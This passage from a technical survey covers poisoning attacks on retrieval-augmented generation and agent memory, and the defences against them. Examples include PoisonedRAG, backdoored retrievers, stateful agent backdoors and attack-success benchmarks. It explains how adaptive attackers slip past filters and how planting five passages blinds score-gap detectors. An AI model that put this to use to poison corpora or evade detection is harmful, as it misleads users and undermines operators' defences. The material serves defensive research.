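Suppose that, without an attack, the winning answer leads its closest rival by m votes. The attacker then replaces k′ of the k passages. Each replacement can take at most one vote from the winner and give at most one to a rival, so it reduces the lead by at most 2. After k′ replacements the lead is at least m − 2k′, and the original answer still wins if

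m > 2k′

The proof makes no assumption about what the planted passages say, so it also holds against an attacker who knows the defence. These are the results for k = 5:

| Votes without an attack | Lead | Replacements it always survives | Worst case with one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5 | 2 | 2–3 |
| 4–1 | 3 | 1 | 2–3 |
| 3–2 | 1 | 0 | 2–3 |
| 2–0, three passages with no answer | 2 | 0 | 1–1 |

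The winning answer's lead in votes can't exceed k, the number of retrieved passages, so the guarantee never holds when half or more of them are planted. With five passages, three planted ones can outvote two genuine ones. In most of the main PoisonedRAG tests all five are planted, so every vote comes from a planted passage.

The problem in the last row of the table is more common, since a clean top five for Natural Questions usually contains fewer than three passages that support the correct answer. The shop is in a worse position because only passage B gives the right deadline. Once E pushes B out of the top two, the only vote cast is for 7 days.

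RobustRAG combines keywords from the separate answers, or the generator's word-by-word predictions, instead of counting whole answers. Its guarantees hold only for a limited number of corrupted passages. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that reading passages separately requires several that can each answer the question alone, and that running the generator once per passage takes a lot of computation. Such passages are especially hard to find for HotpotQA, whose questions draw on multiple pages.

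*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses information about how reliable each passage is, such as its search rank. It links passages that contradict each other, then looks for the largest set with no contradictions, favouring the more reliable passages. Relying on rank makes sense for a web search engine that already penalises spam. It would be less useful where the ranking reflects only similarity to the query, because planted passages often rank first.

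ShieldRAG first drops passages whose word overlap with the question is unusually low or high, then has the generator answer the question from each remaining passage separately. It writes a new query for each answer, searches again without the passages it has already used, and combines the filtered evidence with the generator's own knowledge.

Wei and colleagues tested ShieldRAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B and five planted documents per question, drawn from three attacks. ShieldRAG answered 77% of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 5%. The figures were 68% and 13% for TrustRAG, 29% and 58% for RobustRAG, and 30% and 64% with no defence. ShieldRAG's second search still returned planted text for 58% of the questions. An attacker who planted more than five documents per question would probably leave more planted text for that search to find.

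ShieldRAG was also tested against an attacker who knew its retriever and the thresholds of its word-overlap filter. On HotpotQA, ten rounds of rewriting raised the average number of planted documents that passed the first filter from 1.07 to 2.27 per question. The attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 20% to 27%, so the later stages still helped. But this attacker tried to evade only one part of the defence.

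### Blocking attention between passages

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to process each token using information from earlier tokens. In an ordinary RAG prompt, a false passage can therefore change how the model represents a genuine passage that comes after it. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) blocks this influence. Tokens in a passage can use earlier tokens from the same passage and from the operator's instructions, but not from other passages. Tokens in the question and answer can still use all earlier tokens, so the generator can combine facts from several passages and needs to run only once.

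The researchers put one planted document directly among five retrieved passages, with Llama 8B as the generator. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 41% to 17% on Natural Questions and from 68% to 41% on HotpotQA. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on Natural Questions and from 15% to 23% on HotpotQA.

The method is weaker against several planted documents. When two of five passages were planted on Natural Questions, it lowered the attack success rate from 52% to 39%. RAGDefender, a filter that compares passages for similarity, lowered it to 19%, and the two combined lowered it to 16%. With a single planted document, the filter alone lowered the rate only to 33%.

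Dekel and colleagues also tested attackers who could see the genuine passages or revise their document after seeing the defended system's reply, and sparse attention still did better than ordinary attention. Choosing the planted document closest to the genuine passages gave an ASR of 23%, compared with 15% for the most distant one. Without an attack, sparse attention made answers less accurate, but short fine-tuning fully recovered the loss. Operators who use a closed model through a web service can't change its attention, so only the provider could add this defence.

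### Inspecting the generator's internal activity

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, look for signs of poisoning in the generator's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They record the activations at the prompt's last token, across all the model's layers, both when they attack a RAG system and when it answers correctly from genuine passages. They then train a small neural network to place the two kinds of record far apart. The network labels a new answer by finding the closest match among 100 labelled examples.

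Across five generators and three question sets, RevPRAG detected 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of the correct ones. It worked about as well with one planted text as with five, and checking an answer took about two milliseconds.

False alarms would still be a problem if attacks were rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned and the detector catches 98% of these, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 answers, it would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than one alert in ten would be real. The detector is also trained only on correct answers and successful attacks, so it is unclear how it would label an ordinary mistake. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt to it but report no test of this. Like sparse attention, the method requires access to the model's internals.

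*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a system that identifies the words in each passage that most influence the generator. TRACE raises an alert if the same influential words recur across several passages, since these words are often the attacker's answer. In its balanced setting, it caught about 88% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 13%. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39%. Voting relies on agreement between passages, which TRACE can mistake for an attack.

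### Tracing and deleting planted texts

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts after a user has reported a wrong answer. RAGForensics runs the user's question through the retriever again and asks a language model whether each retrieved passage would lead to the reported answer, regardless of the answer's truth. It removes the passages that would and searches again until it has found k passages that would not.

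If a customer reports the 7-day deadline, the first search returns A and E, and the model flags E. The next search returns A and B. Neither supports 7 days, so the process stops and the shop can delete E. RAGForensics examines only three of the five passages. In a corpus of millions, it would also read only those nearest the question.

In tests on three question sets, with both versions of PoisonedRAG and with planted instructions, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. The results on Natural Questions stayed about the same with up to 40 planted texts per question. The choice of model matters more than the number of planted texts. When Chen and colleagues ran RAGForensics on three small open models, it detected between 85% and 99% of the attacks.

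RAGForensics was also tested against attackers who had full knowledge of the method. One attack added a claim that the planted text supported the correct answer, and another put the correct answer inside the text. Neither worked well, and RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts.

Tracing depends on someone noticing the wrong answer and reporting it honestly. A customer who believes the 7-day deadline has no reason to report it. The model's judgement doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so someone who reported the correct 30-day deadline as wrong could get passage B flagged. An operator should therefore check each text before deleting it. Zhang and colleagues add that the method can't trace attacks that cause random errors instead of one chosen answer. Deleting a poisoned text also doesn't remove false claims already copied into a knowledge graph or repair a backdoored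 retriever.

### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark compared seven defences on the same 13 attacks. Two defences filter out suspicious passages, using perplexity or the length of the embedding vector. Paraphrasing rewords the user's question. InstructRAG has the generator explain which passages are useful, and AstuteRAG compares the passages with the generator's own knowledge. RobustRAG and TrustRAG work as described above. These are some of the ASRs on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator:

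| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | Perplexity | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 62% | 60% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 83% | 89% | 62% | 69% | 26% | 4% |
| Planted order | 94% | 93% | 94% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 3% |
| Optimised blocker document | 59% | 55% | 63% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 99% | 48% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 49% | 2% |
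| Phantom | 0% | 30% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The perplexity filter had almost no effect, and the vector-length filter did no better. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG were very good at preventing refusals but much worse at preventing false answers. TrustRAG kept the ASR at 6% or below for all 13 attacks on this question set, but Zhang and colleagues conclude from all their tests that TrustRAG only partly counters poisoning.

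TrustRAG looks less effective when measured by accuracy than by attack success rate alone. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, it gave the attacker's answer to 5% of the questions and the correct answer to 68%, so about 27% got some other answer or none.

Phantom failed completely in this benchmark, so its row is almost a test without an attack. Accuracy on its questions was 99% with no defence, 98% with InstructRAG, 84% with RobustRAG, 82% with TrustRAG and 69% with paraphrasing. The 30% ASR for paraphrasing probably comes from the defence itself, because Phantom's aim in this test was to make the system refuse, and any refusal that paraphrasing caused would count as a successful attack.

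### Accuracy when nobody is attacking

Wei and colleagues measured accuracy on a clean corpus directly. These are the results with GPT-4o, on 100 questions from each set:

| System | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| RAG, no defence | 81% | 82% | 91% |
| RobustRAG | 43% | 71% | 80% |
| InstructRAG | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| AstuteRAG | 75% | 88% | 94% |
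| TrustRAG | 77% | 93% | 94% |
| ShieldRAG | 86% | 94% | 95% |

RobustRAG lost the most on HotpotQA, which is consistent with the objection to reading passages separately. TrustRAG and ShieldRAG appear to reduce performance little or not at all. But GPT-4o did at least as well without retrieval as with undefended RAG on all three datasets, so a defence could score highly here by ignoring the passages and relying on the model's memory.

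Both defences use that memory. When the researchers removed this step from ShieldRAG, with Llama 3.1 8B and five planted documents per Natural Questions question, accuracy fell from 77% to 68% and the ASR rose from 5% to 14%. The rest of the defence therefore still helped, but none of these tests measured how well it would protect private facts, such as the shop's deadline, that the generator has never learned.

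### Four answers to each question

An overall ASR can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) recorded four answers to each question, with and without planted passages and with and without the defence, while keeping the question, the attacker's answer and the generator the same. They tested PoisonedRAG on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the main generator and k = 5. They adapted the defences to a common set-up, so the results may differ from those of the original versions.

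With one planted passage on HotpotQA, these were the numbers of answers that contained the attacker's answer:

| Retrieved passages | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG seems to have had no effect on the poisoned questions. In fact, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 outputs and introduced it into 20 others. If P is the share of questions on which a defence prevents the attacker's answer and J the share on which it introduces it, the net reduction is

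N = P − J

A study that reported only the 20 prevented answers would therefore make TrustRAG look effective. Subtracting the counts on clean passages would also be misleading. The attack added 43 target answers without the defence (60 − 17) and 31 with it (60 − 29), but this apparent improvement of 12 comes entirely from TrustRAG's higher count on clean passages.

### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

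These counts come from string matching, so they include answers that mention the false claim only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed TrustRAG answers and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the generator mentioned the attacker's answer but questioned or rejected the evidence for it.

They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim, without telling it which defence was in use. The table compares the two measures for one planted passage. KeywordAgg is their adaptation of RobustRAG, and the prompt tells the generator to be cautious about unreliable evidence.

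| Defence | HotpotQA, matched | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, matched | Natural Questions, endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Cautionary prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG appears useless when measured by string matching but is clearly the best defence when measured by endorsement. On Natural Questions, whether it beats KeywordAgg depends on the measure used. The cautionary prompt made results worse on both measures, and on HotpotQA it raised endorsements from 35 to 61. An operator might well assume such a prompt is harmless and add it without testing it.

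The results of string matching also depend on how much of each answer the researchers save. An early version of their software kept only the first line of KeywordAgg's answers, and string matching found the attacker's answer in 23 of the 100 HotpotQA outputs. Once they had recovered the full text, it found the attacker's answer in 60.

The judge was undecided about 9 to 13 of the 100 answers in each cell of the table. In a check of 100 outputs, people agreed with 64 of its 69 definite decisions about endorsement. It was much less useful for measuring any loss of ordinary accuracy, because it couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answers were correct for 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions. TrustRAG's answers are often long, and Dahal and Xiong consider its effect on ordinary accuracy unresolved.

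### A detector that fails when the attack grows

The researchers also tested detectors that examine the retrieval scores and make the system decline to answer when they look unusual. One detector measures the gap between scores, and another measures how widely they are spread. The researchers set the thresholds on clean questions to give a false alarm rate of 1%.

On HotpotQA, each of these two detectors caught 59 of the 60 outputs that contained the attacker's answer when there was one planted passage, but none of 96 when there were five. A single planted passage scores far above the genuine ones, but five planted passages fill the top five with similar scores, so no gap remains. On Natural Questions, the score-gap detector caught 32 of 64 such outputs with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five. The same drop occurred with Mistral 7B as the generator.

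TrustRAG showed the opposite pattern when answers were scored by string matching. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, it prevented 65 target answers and introduced one, which lowered the total from 96 to 32. A test with a fixed number of planted passages can therefore favour one kind of defence, and an attacker who knows which kind the operator uses can choose a number that it handles poorly.

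### False answers that need a genuine passage

Most of these attacks needed only one false passage. In all 96 successful attacks on HotpotQA, which used five planted passages, one of the five was enough to reproduce the attacker's answer after the researchers removed the other four.

Dahal and Xiong therefore built a separate test, the split-knowledge probe, in which the false answer is meant to follow only from a planted passage combined with a genuine one. In the shop, a genuine passage might give clearance goods a 7-day return period, and a planted one might falsely list Velmo lamps as clearance goods. Together they imply a 7-day return period for Velmo lamps, which neither passage states on its own.

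For each question, the researchers compared the generator's answers under four conditions: with both passages present, with only the genuine one, with only the planted one, and with neither. The other retrieved passages stayed the same. A case counted as a true combination only if the attacker's answer appeared when both passages were present and under no other condition.

Such cases were rare. Out of 311 HotpotQA questions, 27 responses contained the attacker's answer, and only 7 met the strict test. In 17 of the 27, a planted passage by itself was enough to produce the attacker's answer. With Llama 3.1 70B, 18 responses contained the attacker's answer and none met the strict test. The retriever found both passages for only 149 of the 311 questions, so the probe often failed at retrieval, before the generator could combine them.

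TrustRAG stopped 6 of the 7 strict cases. However, it also introduced the attacker's answer into 20 other outputs, as measured by string matching, and the total number of matching outputs rose from 27 to 37. The judge did not check these outputs, so some of the 20 may mention the false answer only to reject it.

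## Why surveys treat the retrieval store as a separate lifecycle stage

Defences against planted passages can act at several points in a RAG system. Surveys of attacks on language models similarly sort attacks by lifecycle stage, a phase in building or running a model system that has its own data, owners and defences. The surveys differ on where attacks on retrieval belong. PoisonedRAG appears under training in one survey, under inference in others, and under memory in a study of agents.

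### Training, inference or a separate stage

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into three phases: pretraining, fine-tuning and inference, when the finished model is in use. Zhou, Ni and colleagues put attacks on retrieval under inference, in a group called "knowledge poisoning". They reason that the model's parameters are fixed by then, so an attacker can only manipulate prompts or outside material. PoisonedRAG and BadRAG fit this description. But the group also includes TrojanRAG and the grammatical-error attack by Long and colleagues, which both depend on training the retriever while the generator's parameters stay fixed.

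*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) classifies PoisonedRAG as a training-phase attack that modifies the training dataset. This contradicts the survey's own description, in which the attacker adds text to an external database and the retriever fetches it at inference time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) has a similar inconsistency, defining poisoning and backdoor attacks as manipulating training data but including an attack on a RAG database that it calls training-free.

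*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts only attacks on training or fine-tuning as poisoning, so it leaves out passages planted in a retrieval corpus. An operator who used the review as a checklist of poisoning risks would overlook the corpus.

He and colleagues divide the lifecycle into six stages. Three are training stages: pretraining, instruction tuning (on example requests and answers) and preference learning (on people's choices between answers). The other three are inference stages, which include retrieval-based applications and fine-tuning for a particular task. Fine-tuning is presumably placed there because it usually happens after the developer releases the model. Their inference stages therefore include some changes to weights, unlike those of Zhou and colleagues.

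Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make retrieval and memory one of eight lifecycle stages, and they treat each stage as a security boundary as well as a step in time. They argue that the word "poisoning" is not enough, because the poisoned object might be pretraining data, a retrieval corpus, a tool's description or an agent's memory. They also distinguish an attacker who influences training data from one who controls web pages, emails or tickets that a system may later retrieve.

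| Survey | Stages | Where attacks on retrieval go |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Pretraining, fine-tuning, inference | Inference |
| Xu and Parhi | Training, inference, service deployment | Training, for PoisonedRAG |
| He and colleagues | Pretraining, instruction tuning, preference learning, downstream fine-tuning, training-free adaptation, retrieval-based applications | Retrieval-based applications |
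| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, deployment and maintenance | Retrieval and memory |

### Finer divisions within retrieval

Other researchers divide retrieval itself into stages. In their survey of RAG security, Xu and colleagues follow outside knowledge through six steps: external sources, indexing, retrieval and reranking, prompt assembly, generation, and delivery of the answer and repair of any damage.

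The SLOT taxonomy describes each attack by its surface, objective and target. The surface is where the attacker acts, and the L stands for the layer of defence at that same point. The objective is to damage integrity, availability or confidentiality. The target is either a known question or a claim that the attacker wants to promote across many future questions.

| Attack surface | Example | Matching layer of defence |
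|---|---|---|
| Knowledge poisoning | PoisonedRAG | Source checks, corpus integrity and repair |
| Manipulation of retrieval | Clop and Teglia's backdoored retriever | Hardening of retrieval |
| Exploitation of retrieved context | Phantom | Isolation of passages, robust generation |
| Extraction of private knowledge | Testing whether a document is in the corpus | Access control and privacy |

Xu and colleagues call the taxonomy mutually exclusive, but some attacks fit two surfaces. BadRAG and Phantom both plant text that responds to a trigger, yet the survey lists BadRAG under knowledge poisoning and Phantom under exploitation of context. The survey also describes PR-Attack as bridging two surfaces, because the attack pairs planted texts with triggers in the query.

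Lin and colleagues divide the lifecycle of an agent's memory into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. These phases help trace an attack from the malicious web page an agent reads to the harmful action it takes weeks later. A detector that examines one exchange at a time would see only one of these events. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the phases can blur, for example when a system summarises its memory continuously.

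Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, divide an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use. At step t, the agent makes a plan p_t, retrieves material m_t and receives a tool's output o_t. All three join the context x_t for the next step:

x_(t+1) = x_t ∪ {p_t, m_t, o_t}

A false passage can therefore influence later plans even if the agent never retrieves it again. Feng and colleagues tested seven earlier attacks and classified PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison as memory attacks. These are average attack success rates for question answering, coding and driving tasks. The rates in the last three columns depend on how much of the memory store was poisoned.

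| Models | Planning | Tools | Memory, 10% poisoned | Memory, 20% | Memory, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 60.3% | 53.1% | 78.0% | 97.7% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 75.4% | 97.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 54.5% | 33.3% | 55.5% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 38.9% | 70.8% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that memory is the most vulnerable stage, but their main results match the column for 20% poisoning. At 10%, memory attacks are the most successful only for Gemini. The abstract also calls the GPT figures rates of "trigger persistence", but the results table labels them as success rates, and they don't measure how long an effect lasts.

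### The argument for a separate stage

The argument for separating the retrieval store from the rest of a model's life has six premises:

- The store changes after the developer releases the model.
- Other people own it and write to it.
- An attacker needs write access to the store and no part in training.
- The attack takes effect without changing any weights.
- The effect ends when the operator removes the text.
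- The operator needs different defences.

The premises about change, ownership and defences are directly relevant to how a stage is defined. Those about access, weights and removal help explain why the defences differ. The table compares each premise with training-data poisoning.

| | Planted text in a retrieval store | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the data | At any time while the system runs | No effect until somebody trains on the new data |
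| Owners and writers | The operator, its staff and suppliers, and sometimes customers or the public | The developer and its contractors, plus the public for web text |
| What the attacker needs | Write access, and a passage that ranks well for the question | Text that gets through data cleaning and an effect that survives later training |
| How it takes effect | The generator reads the passage | Training changes the weights |
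| How it ends | The operator deletes the passage and anything derived from it | Somebody retrains or replaces the model |
| Typical defences | Source lists, retrieval filters, freshness checks, separation of users' memories | Data provenance, removal of duplicates, poisoning scans, tests for triggers |

### Static stores and shared owners

The difference between a retrieval store and a model is that an operator can change the store without training anything. Models also change after release, when developers publish new versions. A store can be as static as a training set if an operator loads one Wikipedia snapshot and never updates it.

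Some training attacks can also change after release. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoored agent downloads a script that the attacker can rewrite at any time without touching the model again. The weights fix the link between the trigger and the script's address, but not the harm the script causes.

Ownership is clearest when a business buys a model from one company and fills the corpus with its own documents. It is less clear when one company trains the model and runs the search engine, or when a firm fine-tunes a model on the same files that its assistant searches. The people who can add text to the corpus and to the training data also overlap, because anyone can publish a web page that ends up in a search index or a pretraining dataset. The ability to repair the damage usually still differs, since a shop can delete passage E today but can't retrain its supplier's model.

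### A retriever trained to misbehave

Planting a passage requires no training and changes no weights, but a backdoored retriever is created by training and acts at retrieval. The surveys mostly classify it by where it acts. Xu and colleagues list Clop and Teglia's attack under manipulation of retrieval, although their threat model excludes attackers who control the model's parameters. Feng and colleagues call TrojanRAG a memory attack. Both classifications make sense only if "the model" means the generator.

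Recording both where an attack enters and where it takes effect would be clearer. A backdoored retriever enters when someone trains it or when the operator downloads it. In the eight-stage scheme, a tampered download belongs under packaging and supply chain, but its effect appears under retrieval and memory.

Fendley and colleagues' terms for attacks on language models are also useful for retrievers. Long and colleagues' attack is data poisoning, which an operator could prevent by checking the training pairs. To prevent TrojanRAG, which is model poisoning, the operator would have to check the supplier.

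"Retrieval" and "the retrieval store" should also name different stages, because the backdoor that Xu, Hua and Xiao built works with a clean corpus. The premises about access and weights hold for the store, but not for everything that can go wrong during retrieval.

### What training poison has to survive

A planted passage reaches the generator without passing through any training, whereas poison in early training data must survive the later stages. He et al. argue that it often won't. Poison from instruction tuning may lose its effect during preference learning, and even examples in the user's prompt can weaken it.

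Hu and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes overcome this. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the attack's success rate within 32 attempts against their largest agent was already 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and it hardly changed in later stages. The rate was low straight after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format of agent requests. A developer who tested for the backdoor only then could have missed it.

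### Deleted text that stays in the system

Deleting a passage doesn't always end its effect. Suppose the shop's assistant saves and reuses its answers to common questions. After the shop deletes passage E, customers could still receive the saved answer with the 7-day deadline. Graph summaries, agents' memories and the hidden false entries that MITRE describes cause the same problem.

Lin and colleagues propose a measurable standard for deletion. Let M_t be the memory store at time t, X the content to remove, F_X the deletion operation, and Q_X a collection of questions designed to recover X. The system has forgotten X if

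Pr[Expose_X(q, F_X(M_t)) = 1] ≤ ε, for q drawn from Q_X

Expose_X is 1 when the store's response reveals enough to reconstruct X, and ε is the highest acceptable rate. The shop could apply this by deleting E, asking many questions about returns and counting how often the 7-day deadline reappears. The system could pass this test and still fail later if the surviving text responds to a trigger that none of the questions included.

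Lin and colleagues argue that verified forgetting depends on being able to restore an earlier version, which depends on records of where each entry came from, which in turn depend on authorised writing. An operator who starts keeping these records only after an attack may be unable to find every copy of the poisoned content.

Removing poisoned text from a store is still easier than removing a backdoor from a model's weights. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows an effective way to remove a backdoor from a deployed model if the model learned it in fine-tuning. Deleting poisoned text from a store works as long as everything the system has made from that text is deleted too.

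*Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that uses both the model's weights and the agent's memory. The attacker fine-tunes a backdoor into a model, which the victim deploys in an agent. When the backdoor activates, the agent writes the attack's progress to its memory and continues in a later session. Clearing the memory would interrupt the attack, but it could start again because the backdoor would still be in the weights. Replacing the model would remove the backdoor but leave the malicious records in memory.

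### One page in an index and a training set

If somebody falsely claims on a web page that Corvin makes Velmo lamps, a search engine might index the page this week, and a developer might collect it for a training set months later. Removing the page from the index would stop an assistant from retrieving it, but the developer's copy would remain. A model trained on that copy might then repeat the claim without retrieving anything.

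The page would probably be much less effective in training, where it would be one document among billions. In the index, it would only need to outrank the few pages about who makes Velmo lamps. An attacker targeting both would have to meet two different requirements, and an investigator would have to check both.

However, the same wording might work in both training data and a retrieval store. Hu and colleagues' most effective training documents read like technical documentation, and an agent that retrieved one might follow it as a genuine guide. They did not test this, but it is plausible because planted passages also work by presenting false claims as facts.

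Poisoned retrieval can also affect later training. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that errors and traces of attacks can reinforce themselves when text written by models returns to training data without a record of its origin. If a poisoned assistant's answers appear online, a later model could learn the false claim from them even after the original page is gone. Retrieval can still be a separate stage, provided that records connect it to training. SLOT's first step, external sources, is a natural place to connect them because the same page can feed both.

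### Is retrieval only one kind of input?

*Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) lists RAG as one inference-time threat beside in-context learning, in which a model imitates examples in its prompt. A good argument for this grouping is that the generator receives the same words whether a user pastes passage E into the prompt or the retriever supplies it. If the rest of the prompt is also the same, the generator should behave the same way. A defence that trains it to handle untrusted text should therefore work for retrieved passages, pasted documents and tool outputs. NIST's broad category of indirect prompt injection follows similar reasoning.

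But this argument covers only what happens once the prompt exists, not how E got into it or why thousands of other customers might receive E too. A stored passage can affect every matching question until the operator deletes it, while a pasted one affects the conversation it was pasted into. The operator can also look for a stored passage when nobody is asking anything.

Xu and colleagues use similar criteria to decide which risks to include. They include a risk if outside knowledge carries it, gives the attacker a new way in, or makes the harm last longer or spread further. This excludes a jailbreak that a user types directly into the prompt.

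A defender of the broader view could fairly object that other inputs also persist. An operator's standing instructions may include fixed examples, and poisoned examples there would affect every user without any retrieval. This suggests that the important distinction is between stored and temporary input, and that retrieval is only the most common way of using stored input. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang partly follow this distinction by grouping memory with retrieval, but they put prompts in another stage.

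The disagreement is partly about the level of detail. He et al. place retrieval within inference but still give it its own stage. Classifying retrieval as inference does no harm if the operator also records that the store persists, who can write to it and how to clean it. The classification is misleading if readers take "inference" to mean that the threat comes only from the current user's prompt.

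### What the separate stage shows a defender

Zhou and colleagues treat knowledge poisoning as its own group of attacks but sort defences into just two phases, pre-training and post-training. Neither phase is an obvious place for rules about who may add a document, or for a way to restore an earlier version of the corpus. A separate stage for the store makes it easier to notice when these controls are missing.

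SLOT shows a similar gap in the research. Xu and colleagues find that most defences act during or after retrieval, although the longest-lasting harm begins when malicious text enters the store. They discuss five methods for protecting or repairing the store and 20 for hardening retrieval or generation. Two of the five trace poisoned passages only after a wrong answer has appeared. The survey is not exhaustive, and the count does not measure how well each method works, but Lin and colleagues found the same imbalance for agents' memories, where defences concentrate on retrieval and far fewer cover storing, sharing and forgetting.

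One underused approach is to check claims as they enter the store. Xu and colleagues describe RAGShield, which checks whether numerical claims are consistent across sources and over time. In the shop, such a system could flag the conflict between E's 7-day deadline and B's 30 days before any customer asked about returns. It would still need a way to tell a false deadline from a real change of policy.

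Separate records for each stage can also expose an attack that barely changes the overall accuracy score. In one of Feng and colleagues' coding tests, AgentPoison succeeded in 88% of cases with the model Qwen 2.5 72B, but the agent's accuracy fell only from 78% without an attack to 76%. Their software logs the agent's plan, retrieved material and tool output at every step, so an investigator can see where the malicious text first appeared.

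Checking each stage separately can miss attacks that exploit the connections between stages. Xu and colleagues report that current benchmarks test only attackers who act on one surface at a time. A retriever may pass its tests on a clean corpus, and the corpus may pass a review with a clean retriever, while the two together return a planted passage whenever a question contains a trigger. An operator would have to test the retriever and corpus together, using questions that contain the trigger, to detect the attack.
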